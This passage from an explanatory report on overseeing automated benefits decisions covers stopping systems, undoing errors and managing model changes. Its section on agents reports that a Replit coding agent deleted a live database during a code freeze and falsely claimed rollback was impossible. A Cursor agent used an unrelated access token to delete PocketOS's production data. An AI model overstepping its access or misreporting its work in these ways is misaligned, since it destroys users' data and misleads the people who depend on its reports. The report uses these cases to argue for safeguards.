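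In Ruth's office, the caseworker would open the payroll records, note whether the claimant seemed to qualify, and only then see the score and label. If the two disagreed, the caseworker would have to write down which fact they based their decision on. The caseworker could still tell that the model had flagged every claim on the list. The office could mix in some unflagged claims, but this would add work.

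This takes longer, so it suits decisions that can wait. Users may also dislike it. Zerilli and colleagues report a possible trade-off in which designs that force people to pay attention reduce overreliance but get lower ratings. An office that judges its software by staff satisfaction may therefore remove the feature that helps most.

#### Planting known errors

People who rarely see an error tend to stop looking for one. X-ray security screening counters this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught them. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests similar checks for people who oversee automated decisions, but gives no figures for how much they help. A weapon in a bag is easier to define than a wrong benefits decision, so a benefits office would have to choose its test cases carefully.

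Planted cases can also measure the values in the formula above. If the office plants 50 flags that it knows are wrong and the staff dismiss 30, they catch about 60% of errors, give or take 14 percentage points. The office needs more cases to measure how often staff overturn correct flags, because their review helps at 5% but not at 10%. With 400 correct flags, an estimate of 5% would be accurate to about two percentage points.

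The planted claims must be fictitious so that no household loses money. Staff should know about the tests, and managers shouldn't use the results to punish individuals. Otherwise caseworkers may start dismissing anything that looks like a test.

#### A second reviewer

Whether a second reviewer helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each reviewer in the earlier example catches 60% of errors and overturns 5% of correct outputs, and they judge independently. If either can overturn an output, together they correct 84 errors and introduce about 88, a small net loss compared with the small net gain from one reviewer. If both have to agree, they correct 36 errors and introduce about two, for a net gain of 34.

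The stricter rule would be worse for Ruth, because a caseworker who spotted the duplicate entry would have to persuade a colleague before dismissing the flag. An office that considers wrongful suspensions much more harmful than wrongful payments should let either reviewer dismiss a flag.

Real reviewers are also less independent than this calculation assumes. The EDPS distinguishes checking in sequence, where the second person sees the first person's decision, from checking in parallel, where neither knows what the other decided. In sequence, the second reviewer may defer to the first, just as the first may have deferred to the software. Parallel review keeps reviewers from deferring to each other, but two people who see only the score and the label will still tend to make the same mistake.

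#### Training, warnings and accountability

Training helps more if it includes examples of the system failing. The EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias, though training doesn't eliminate it. Zerilli and colleagues found early evidence from simulated trials that judges rely less on a risk assessment if they are warned that its accuracy is relatively low.

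They also report that people use algorithms more critically when they have to answer for their decisions. This can go wrong when only one choice needs a justification, as in Poland, where counsellors had to justify changing a profile but not accepting one. An office could ask for a short reason in both cases. To confirm Ruth's flag, the caseworker would then have had to name the second employer and the wages it paid, and would have found that the wages from both companies were the same.

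## How can a running system be stopped and its errors undone?

Dismissing the flag on Ruth's claim would have protected her, but the model would have kept flagging her colleagues. To protect them too, somebody has to stop all or part of the system. That requires a signal that something is wrong, a named person with the authority to act on it, a control that works, and a fallback that can handle the workload. The office then has to find and reverse the wrong decisions the system made before it stopped.

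### Choosing what to stop

The manager in Ruth's office can stop one function by turning off suspensions while the model keeps scoring claims. She can stop the whole system, so that it produces no scores. She can also move some cases to staff, such as every claim with two employers on record, and leave the rest to the model.

Moving cases disrupts the office least, but she has to know which claims the fault affects, and she probably won't know that on the first morning, so turning off suspensions is usually the better first step. Scores do no harm while nobody acts on them, and the maintainer can use them to find the fault. She would need to halt everything if other teams relied on the same scores, for example to choose which claimants to investigate.

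The stop control has to cover every route by which the system can affect a claimant. When Australia's employment department paused its automatic cancellations in July 2024, it missed one route, through which another 45 people lost their payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also found that the department had taken significantly too long to pause the cancellations after discovering the error. In Ruth's office, the best place for the switch is probably the payment system, because it can block a suspension whatever produced it, even on a Sunday when the provider can't be reached.

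People may struggle with a control they have never practised using. The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had too little training and information about an automated system that sometimes pushed the nose down. They hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies. An office can practise with little effort. The manager could turn off suspensions for an hour on a quiet day, enter some fictitious claims and check that no suspension takes effect. She should also name a deputy for evenings and holidays, and put in writing that either of them may stop the system without asking first.

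Some stops can be automatic. The EDPS recommends that a welfare system alert a person, and if necessary hand over the case, when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. That rule would have flagged Ruth's claim. But it only works for conflicts that someone anticipated, and the EDPS warns against assuming that a system will recognise every case it can't handle.

### What each minute of delay costs

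The number of wrong decisions depends on how quickly people react:

wrong decisions = decisions per minute × error rate × minutes to detect, decide and switch off

Suppose a system much busier than the one in Ruth's office makes 50 decisions a minute, and a fault makes 2% of them wrong, or one a minute. If staff take 360 minutes to notice the fault, 30 to decide what to do and 10 to switch the system off, the fault lasts 400 minutes and causes 400 wrong decisions.

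Most of the delay comes before anybody notices the fault, and counting refusals each hour could shorten it. Suppose the system handles 3,000 applications an hour and normally refuses 10% of them, or about 300. If the fault makes it refuse another 2% of all applications, the hourly count rises to about 360. An alarm set at 350 would usually go off within the first hour or two. If the system ran day and night, chance alone would set the alarm off about once a month. Real applications vary more than this, for example on Monday mornings, so staff would have to adjust the threshold.

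| Change | Detect | Decide | Switch off | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 min | 30 min | 10 min | 400 |
| Faster switch | 360 min | 30 min | 1 min | 391 |
| Duty manager may act alone | 360 min | 5 min | 10 min | 375 |
| Alarm that goes off after an hour | 60 min | 30 min | 10 min | 100 |
| All three | 60 min | 5 min | 1 min | 66 |

Letting the duty manager act alone takes almost no work and prevents 25 wrong decisions. The alarm might take a few days of programming and prevents 300, so speeding up detection prevents the most mistakes for the work involved. The faster switch prevents nine. However, the alarm would miss a fault that wrongly refused some people and wrongly approved an equal number, so staff should still check a random sample of decisions.

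A manager may hesitate to stop the system because the alarm could be false. In this example, an unnecessary one-hour stop delays 3,000 decisions by up to an hour, while leaving a faulty system running for an hour produces 60 wrong decisions. If applicants can easily wait an hour, she should stop the system before investigating.

The organisation can also wait before it carries out a decision. If it holds every refusal for two hours, staff can cancel the ones still waiting when they stop the system. Of the 400 wrong refusals, only those from the first 280 minutes reach applicants. With the alarm as well, the total delay is 100 minutes, which is shorter than the hold, so no wrong refusals reach applicants. A two-hour hold does little harm to somebody who would be refused anyway, but it would be a bad idea for urgent decisions.

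### The fallback

Applications keep arriving after a system is stopped. If 3,000 arrive every hour and each takes an employee ten minutes, the organisation needs 500 people at work to keep up, and it may have bought the system to avoid employing them. The fallback therefore usually has to do less than the system did. For example, 25 people could decide the most urgent 5% of cases while the other cases wait.

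Before a system is stopped, somebody should decide what happens to the people waiting for decisions. A benefits office can keep paying existing claimants until staff reach their cases. New applicants have no payment to continue, so staff should probably handle their cases first. The office can sometimes switch to an earlier version of the model, provided that version doesn't have the same fault.

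The fallback may also have to last much longer than a few hours. Australia's compliance system has been paused since 2025, according to Shepparton News, and the head of the department told a Senate committee that the department needed an extended period to fix it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had recommended that the department not resume the cancellations until satisfied that it had corrected the errors and that its policies and systems would keep future cancellations lawful.

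### Finding and reversing the wrong decisions

In the example with no alarm, the 400 wrong decisions are among the 20,000 that the system made during the fault. Checking all 20,000 by hand, at ten minutes each, would take more than 3,300 hours. If the log records the model version and the data behind each decision, the maintainer can instead run the same cases through a repaired version and list those whose outcomes change. If 500 do, staff can check them in about 83 hours.

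The search should go back to when the fault began, which may be weeks before anybody noticed it. The repaired version may share some mistakes with the old one, so staff should also check a sample of the cases where the two agree.

The office should reverse harmful decisions without waiting for people to ask, as HMRC did for many families when it checked their payroll records in bulk. The office should be slower to undo mistakes in people's favour, because a claimant who was overpaid may have spent the money on rent in good faith. The claimant should get notice and a chance to reply before the office asks for the money back.

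Australia was less generous to people whose payments it had unlawfully cancelled. By 1 December 2025, 604 of the 964 people affected had received a total of A$872,963.80, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). That is an average of about A$1,445 each. Each cancellation had cost the person four weeks of income support, worth at least A$1,430 at 2025 rates, so the payments probably covered little more than the missed benefit.

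The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable, because people who wanted more had to retrieve old records to prove the effects of the department's own error. About a quarter of them had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness, mental illness or difficulty with reading and language, which would make that paperwork especially hard. The Ombudsman recommended that the department explain the error and the remedy in plain language and use all relevant information available. It also recommended that the department consider both economic and non-economic losses, and help people describe their losses before deciding on compensation.

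Ruth's office could do this in one letter that explains the duplicate payroll entry and tells her how to claim back any late-rent charge.

### Agents that act before anyone can stop them

The delay formula assumes many similar decisions, each of which does limited damage. An AI agent can do all of its damage in one action, so the organisation needs precautions that are in place before the agent starts:

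- Limited permissions. The agent's login gives it only the access its task requires. In Ruth's office, it might read payroll records and draft a suspension but have no right to delete anything.
- Confirmation before irreversible actions. A person approves the action through a channel the agent can't use, such as a message to their phone.
- Backups the agent cannot reach. The office keeps copies of its records under a separate account, and the agent has no password for it.

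An instruction to the agent can't replace any of these. If the prompt forbids deletion but the login allows it, the records are safe only if the model follows the prompt every time. Two companies lost live databases this way, though both eventually got their data back.

#### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a coding platform whose AI agent builds and changes software from instructions in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying it out when the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems, but the freeze evidently didn't take away the agent's access.

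When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent also claimed it had destroyed every version of the database. According to a description quoted by The Stack, the rollback function covers database changes, so looking it up would have given better information than the agent did.

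The main safeguard missing was a barrier between the development and live databases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun separating the two automatically. Replit also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan changes without making them.

#### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes the software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of its live database to 24 April 2026, a Friday. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

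1. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it met a problem with a login credential.
2. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete stored data.
3. With one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, it deleted the storage volume that held the live database. Railway asked for no confirmation.
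4. The backups attached to that volume disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but this made no difference. The newest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails. Restoring the old backup also left some newer customers in the billing system but not in the database, so PocketOS was charging people who no longer had accounts.

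More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable on screen. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while a deletion by direct command took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

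Crane writes that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the set-up process made it easiest to create one with too much access. Either way, a customer who wanted to manage domains ended up with a token that could delete a database.

Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the name of the volume, might not achieve that, because an agent can type a name. His other suggestion, approval by text message or email, seems safer if the agent can't read the messages. The 48-hour delay helps even without a confirmation, but only if somebody notices the loss in time. Somebody would probably notice an empty database quickly, but a few hundred altered bookings might go unnoticed for a month, so a company also needs older backups.

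In both incidents, people spent hours believing they had lost data that still existed. A company can avoid that by restoring a backup to a spare machine every few months, and it will also learn how long a restore takes.

### How ready organisations are to stop a system

Many organisations don't seem to know how fast they could stop an AI system. In a global poll by ISACA (2026), a professional body for IT audit, security and privacy, 56% of more than 3,400 respondents did not know how quickly they could halt one after a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% expected it to take longer. One in five didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

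Only 12% of respondents said their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tests it regularly, according to ISACA. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* puts the share with any such process at 20%. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that a further 39% did not know whether they had one.

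ISACA also polled 681 professionals in Europe in February 2026. Of these, 59% didn't know how fast they could halt a system, and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour. ISACA suggests that most organisations might leave a faulty system running for longer than that, but this goes too far, because a privacy officer may not know the answer when the engineer on duty does. The answers are also estimates, not timings of actual shutdowns. ISACA sells AI training and credentials, so it has a commercial interest in finding a gap. Still, if auditors and security staff don't know whether a shutdown process exists, their organisation probably hasn't rehearsed it with them.

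*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n had none, though they ran autonomously. Only nine of the 30 had a documented sandbox or similar isolation, which limits what an agent can reach.

The researchers relied on public information and didn't test whether the stop controls worked. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Some products may therefore have had controls that the companies hadn't described publicly, and the companies may have added controls to others since.

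Staufer and colleagues also found that some business platforms only let the customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. A company that uses such a platform for invoices, recruitment and customer service would have to halt all three to deal with a fault in one, and its manager would probably take longer than 30 minutes to decide whether to do so.

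## How should a change to a deployed model be managed?

Ruth's office can turn off suspensions in a minute, but it has to repair the fault before turning them on again, and the repair can introduce new faults. The obvious repair, merging payroll entries with identical wages, would have prevented the error in Ruth's case. But it would also halve the recorded income of a claimant who works identical shifts at two care homes for the same hourly rate, and the office would overpay her. A good change procedure catches problems like this before the office uses the new version on real claims.

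### What counts as a change

Anything that can alter the outcome of a case should count as a change, including things outside the model itself:

- Weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The provider retrains the scoring model on last year's claims.
- Prompt, the written instructions a language model receives with each task. Somebody rewords the prompt for the model that drafts the office's letters.
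- Data. The tax authority starts sending incomes weekly instead of monthly.
- Threshold. The office lowers the score for suspension from 0.8 to 0.7.
- Tools. An agent that could only read payroll records gets permission to edit them.
- A supplier's update. The software company replaces a component without the office doing anything.

Small edits can have large effects. If 500 claims a month score above 0.8 and another 700 score between 0.7 and 0.8, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 increases the caseworkers' list from 500 claims to 1,200. If they have 100 hours a month for the list, the average time for each claim drops from 12 minutes to five.

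The office should also use the procedure for changes to the work surrounding the model. HMRC kept much the same matching method when it dropped the early payroll check, but far more families had to prove that they still lived in Britain. A change in the law should also start the procedure, as Australia's automatic cancellations showed.

### Who does what

Most steps need work from both the provider and the deployer:

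| Step | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| List the change | Reports changes to weights, components and built-in tools | Reports changes to thresholds, prompts, local data and office procedure |
| Identify the version | Gives every release its own number | Logs that number together with its own settings |
| Grade the risk | Explains what could go wrong technically | Sets the grade, because it knows what happens to claimants |
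| Test | Runs general tests and shares the results | Runs its own fixed cases |
| Approve | Approves the release for sale | Approves it for use on its own cases |
| Release in stages | Keeps the old and new versions running side by side | Chooses which claims get the new version first |
| Watch | Compares fault reports from all its customers | Counts errors, overrides and successful appeals |
| Roll back | Keeps the old version ready | Gives the order when errors reach the limit |
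| Notify | Warns deployers in advance | Tells staff, and claimants if the change affects them |
| Record | Keeps release notes and old weights | Keeps test results, approvals and the decision log |

The deployer should make the final decision on whether a version goes into use, because a provider with 50 customers can't know that one of them suspends payments two days after a flag while another only sends a letter. If one company is both provider and deployer, someone who didn't write the change should still approve it.

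### Identifying the version

The provider's version number doesn't cover the office's own settings, so the log has to record those too. Two offices that both run version 4.2 can make different decisions about the same claimant if one uses a threshold of 0.8 and the other uses 0.7.

It also helps to change one thing at a time. If Ruth's office installs new weights and lowers the threshold on the same morning, and suspensions double, staff will have to rerun old claims to find out which change caused the increase.

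### Fixed versions and retirement notice

If the scoring model runs on the office's own computers, version 4.2 stays the same until somebody installs 4.3. The language model that drafts the letters runs on the provider's computers, and the office reaches it over an application programming interface (API), a connection through which one program sends requests to another. The provider could replace that model without any visible change in the office's own software.

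Providers commonly offer a model under two kinds of name. A general name points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, so the model behind it can change at any time. A version-specific name, which often includes a date, refers to one fixed set of weights. An office that writes to people about their income should use a version-specific name and log it with every letter.

The provider may still change the safety filters or other software around a fixed version. The office can check for this by sending the same 50 test cases through the model every week. The wording of the letters will vary even if nothing has changed, so staff should check for the facts each letter must contain, such as the deadline and the right to appeal.

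An old version takes up computing capacity, so the provider eventually retires it, and requests to it then fail or go to a successor. Suppose the provider gives 60 days' notice of the shutdown. If the office needs three weeks to test the successor, two to adjust the prompt and four to release the new version in stages, the switch takes 63 days. The office should therefore start testing when the successor comes out, without waiting for the notice.

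After the shutdown, the office can't roll back to the old version. Its reviewers also can't rerun an old decision with corrected data, which is one way Freiesleben and colleagues suggest proving an error. The office should therefore store the full input and output of each decision at least until the appeal period ends, and finish any reruns it needs before the retirement date.

The contract has to cover changes too. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, written for banks, points out that suppliers may modify an underlying model or add AI to an existing product while the contract stays the same. It suggests contract terms on "material changes", but a supplier and a customer may disagree about what is material. They could agree on a set of test cases and require the supplier to notify the customer of any release that changes the result in more than, say, 0.5% of them.

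### Grading the change by risk

The grade should depend on what could happen to people if the change goes wrong. The amount of code changed is a poor guide, since lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 means editing one digit.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has a list of factors that bank examiners may use to sort AI uses into four tiers. According to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the factors are the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how far people can explain the output, and provenance. The list would suit other organisations as well. Steptoe adds that giving an agent more authority can change its risk considerably even if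 the model stays the same.

Ruth's office could use four routes:

| Route | Example | Before release | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Correct a spelling mistake in a letter | Automatic tests | A second maintainer |
| Medium risk | Retrain on newer data from the same sources | All fixed cases, then a staged release | The office manager |
| High risk | Lower the threshold, add a data source or let an agent edit records | The same, plus an independent review | A senior official outside the team |
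| Emergency | Repair a fault that is stopping people's payments | The fixed cases most likely to fail | The duty manager, for ten working days only |

### Testing against fixed cases

Fixed cases are past or invented cases with known right answers that every version of a model must be tested on before release. Citron proposed something similar in 2008 for systems with hand-written rules. The method works equally well for learned models because people can compare a model's answers with the right ones without understanding the model.

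Many of the test cases should come from a random sample of claims that staff have checked. The office should add cases for every type of error that an appeal has uncovered, starting with Ruth's duplicate payroll entry, and invent some awkward cases, such as the claimant with two identical jobs. It should also withhold some cases from the provider, who might otherwise adjust the model to pass them without improving it on others.

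#### What an average hides

Suppose the office has 10,000 fixed cases. The old version gets 90% of them right and the new one gets 92%, so the new one looks better. But the new version gets 3% of the cases that the old one decided correctly wrong:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,730 | 270 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 470 | 530 | 1,000 |
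| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The new version corrects 470 errors and introduces 270. About a third of the people it gets wrong would have received the right decision if the office had kept the old version. The two averages alone don't show this, because they would be the same with any number of new errors from zero to 800.

The office therefore has to run the same cases through both versions and read the 270, which may have something in common. If the set included only 100 claimants with two employers and 60 of them were among the 270, the new version would be wrong about most of that group, even though its overall accuracy had risen.

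The errors may also differ in kind. The 470 corrections might all involve ineligible claimants whom the old version had missed, and the 270 new errors might all involve eligible claimants who would lose their payments. If a wrongful suspension does twice as much harm as a wrongful payment, the new version does more harm than the old one, because its 270 wrongful suspensions do as much harm as 540 wrongful payments and it prevents only 470.

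The office should not reject every version that makes a new mistake, because hardly any update would pass. It could release the new version but send the affected group's cases to caseworkers. It could also run both versions and have staff decide the 740 cases on which the versions disagree, which would take about 123 hours at ten minutes each. If staff decided all of those correctly, accuracy would reach 94.7%.

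### Approval

The person who approves the change should see these new errors as well as the averages. Bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get it changed (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). In a small office, the independent reviewer might come from a neighbouring council that uses the same software.

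The approver should also set the limit at which the new version will be rolled back, and do so before the release. Once the new version is running, its developers may explain away each bad result, and a manager who has announced an improvement will be reluctant to withdraw it.

### Releasing in stages

Before the new version affects anyone, the office can test it in a shadow run, in which both versions score the same live claims but the office uses only the old version's scores. It can then give the new version 1% of claims, then 10%, 50% and all of them. It should choose the claims at random, since a trial in one town may not represent the rest of the region.

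The first stage can reliably catch only a large failure. If the office handles 40,000 claims a month, a 1% stage covers 400 of them. If the old version decides 2% of claims wrongly, the office would expect about eight errors in those 400 and might set the rollback limit at 16. An equally accurate new version would reach that limit by chance less than 1% of the time. A version with a 6% error rate would reach it about 97% of the time, but one with a 3% error rate only about 15%.

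Random trials are even worse at finding rare faults. Only 31 of the office's 40,000 households had Ruth's problem. A random sample of 400 households would miss all 31 about three times out of four, so the duplicate entry needs its own fixed test case.

#### How many cases a trial needs

A rise in errors from 2% to 3% may sound minor, but in this office it means 400 more wrong decisions a month. To detect it, the office could give each version a separate random group of claims and have staff check every decision. Each group would need about this many claims:

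n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97] ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the versions are equally good (5% significance). The 0.84 gives the office an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). Detecting a smaller rise, from 2% to 2.5%, would take about 13,800 claims in each group.

With only 500 claims in each group, the office would expect ten errors from the old version and fifteen from the new one. It would have about a one in six chance of detecting the rise. The supplier could truthfully report that the trial found no significant difference, and the office might take this to mean that the new version was safe.

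Checking 7,600 decisions by hand would take about 1,270 hours at ten minutes each, or a month's work for more than ten reviewers. A shadow run makes the same comparison with much less work. When the two versions agree on whether to flag a claim, they are both right or both wrong, so staff only have to check the claims where they disagree. On 3,800 claims, the old version would make about 76 errors and the new one about 114, so they could disagree on at most about 190. Staff could check those in about 32 hours and would have roughly the same chance of detecting the rise in errors.

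However, a shadow run can't show how caseworkers will respond to the new version. They might dismiss fewer wrong flags if the labels sound more confident, which is a good reason to follow the shadow run with a staged release.

### Watching, rolling back and keeping a record

During the release, the office should track the share of claims flagged, the share of flags dismissed, and the errors in a random sample. It should also track successful appeals, but a claimant with 30 days to reply may not appear in those figures until the new version has reached everyone. The office therefore shouldn't move to the next stage just because nobody has complained.

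Staff should also decide in advance when to compare the results. If they look every day and stop at the first difference that seems significant, they will see far more false alarms than the 5% they planned for. The limit for an immediate rollback can be a simple count, like the 16 errors above.

A rollback also has to work technically. If version 4.3 converts the income records from monthly to weekly figures, version 4.2 may not be able to read them. The office should practise switching back to 4.2 before the first stage begins, and keep the records in both formats until the last stage is over.

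Caseworkers need to hear about the change before it starts, especially if a familiar label will mean something different. Claimants need notice if they have to do anything new or if the office will use new information about them. The record for Ruth's repair might look like this:

- Version: 4.3, threshold 0.8, monthly payroll data.
- Change: merges payroll entries with identical wages when the employer changed during the month.
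- Reason: five successful appeals in March.
- Known weakness: misses duplicates when the two employers report slightly different wages.
- Limit: return to 4.2 after 16 errors in the first 400 claims, and send claimants with two employers to a caseworker.

The condition about a change of employer should protect the claimant with two identical jobs. Testing led to this condition, and if nobody records the reason for it, somebody might remove it a year later to simplify the code.

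### Urgent fixes

Developers often object that approval delays the repairs people need most. If a fault wrongly suspends two households each working day and approval takes 15 working days, 30 more households will lose their payments before the repair is approved. A slow procedure can also make reviewers careless. A committee that meets once a month and has to review 40 changes in an afternoon will probably approve them all after reading only the titles.

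Low-risk and emergency changes should go through a shorter process. A spelling correction can go out the same day. In an emergency, the duty manager can approve a narrow repair after an hour of testing, but the approval expires if the office doesn't complete the remaining tests afterwards. Similarly, under the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks generally validate a model before they first use it, but an urgent business need may justify using it earlier. In that case, the bank should tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

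Often the office can also make the repair less urgent by turning off suspensions until it is ready.

People will be tempted to call ordinary changes emergencies to use the shorter route. The office should therefore count how many changes take each route. If 30 of 40 changes in a year took the emergency route, either the normal route is too slow or people are avoiding it, and the manager needs to find out which.

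### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in approving changes in advance. A manufacturer may need new authorisation when it changes a medical device already on sale. The National Law Review explains that this is awkward for AI, which may need repeated adjustment. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes its intended changes when it first applies, and the FDA authorises them together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

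The FDA (2024) announced its final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. A plan has three parts, which *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology, lists as follows:

1. A description of modifications, which sets out what the manufacturer may change.
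2. A modification protocol, which explains how it will develop and test each change, and what results the change must achieve.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks.

The guidance also gained a section on version control that was not in the 2023 draft, according to Mondaq.

One device updated this way is Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis without an invasive procedure. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions for the update. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share without the disease that it correctly clears). The developers could not test it on any patient whose data they had used in training. They also had to show that the new version was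 non-inferior to the old one in each subgroup, meaning worse by no more than a set margin.

A new version can meet its fixed targets and still be worse than the old one if the old one beat them comfortably. Comparing the two versions should expose that. But a comparison alone would allow a slow decline, because five updates could each be one point worse than the last. The fixed targets limit the total decline. Both checks can miss individual patients whom the old version diagnosed correctly and the new one gets wrong, so a developer should list those patients too.

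Few manufacturers had adopted these plans by 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved that year. Of these, 28 (16.7%) had a plan, and more than half of those were radiology devices. The final guidance was not published until December, so most of these manufacturers had to prepare their applications without it, and the share may have grown since. The FDA can still review changes to a device without a plan, because the manufacturer can apply for each significant change separately.

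Ruth's office could borrow the idea for its contract. The contract could let the provider retrain the model every quarter without asking, if the new version passed the same fixed cases and did no worse for any group of claimants. A new data source would still need full approval. The method can't do much for changes that nobody foresaw, which include many urgent repairs.

### Banks in the United States

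In April 2011, the Federal Reserve issued its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), asking American banks to manage the harm that can come from decisions based on wrong or misused models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2.

The new text ties the amount of checking more closely to risk. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) notes that the 2011 guidance offered no method for sorting models by risk. Under SR 26-2, a bank judges how much a model matters by its purpose and how much business depends on it. An unimportant model may need only an entry in the bank's inventory and some monitoring. How often a bank validates a model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes.

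SR 26-2 also covers models that banks buy. Even if a supplier won't share its code or data, sound practice is for the bank to understand the model's design, validate it and compare its output with actual outcomes. The same approach makes sense for Ruth's office, which can't read the provider's code but can check whether the people the model flagged really had two jobs.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. A bank can still face action if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

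It also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for these systems under their general risk policies. The exclusion is awkward because rapidly evolving systems most need change management. By June, examiners were nonetheless asking banks about AI suppliers, human oversight and "kill switches", according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, which relied on unnamed sources.

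On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that applies mostly to generative and agentic systems. The title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess a system after a material change and document again what the system is allowed to do. It may also adapt its validation to how quickly the system changes and whether it relies on a model that another company continuously updates.

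Steptoe interprets the framework to mean that validating such a system once may not be enough, because updates, prompts or a third party can change its behaviour later. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) advises banks to put any increase in an agent's access, integrations or autonomy through change control. This advice is the law firm's own; the framework creates no new requirements and mostly describes what a bank "may" do. A bank that lets its supplier update a chatbot without testing it has therefore not broken the framework, though it may break consumer law if the chatbot then misleads customers.

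### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements, before it goes on sale. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system complies or alters its intended purpose. These rules will apply to Ruth's provider from December 2027, the postponed start date for benefits systems.

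Like the FDA, the EU lets providers define changes in advance. If a provider described a change in its first assessment and technical documentation, the change doesn't require a new assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A provider might write "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy" and claim that this covers nearly any change. The paper treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model for filling this gap.

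The repair for duplicate payroll entries would probably not be a substantial modification, because the model would still do the same job and its compliance should be unaffected. Letting the model suspend payments without a caseworker probably would be a substantial modification, because the provider assessed the system on the basis that a person could disregard its output. If the office made that change without the provider, it would count as the provider under Article 25 and have all of a provider's duties.

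A new assessment may also be less demanding than it sounds, because providers of benefits and employment systems generally carry it out themselves, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it. The act could also discourage improvements to older systems. Those already on the market when the duties start are generally subject to them only after a significant design change, so a provider might leave a mediocre model alone to avoid the paperwork. But systems meant for public authorities, like the one in Ruth's office, must eventually comply even if nobody changes them.

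### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

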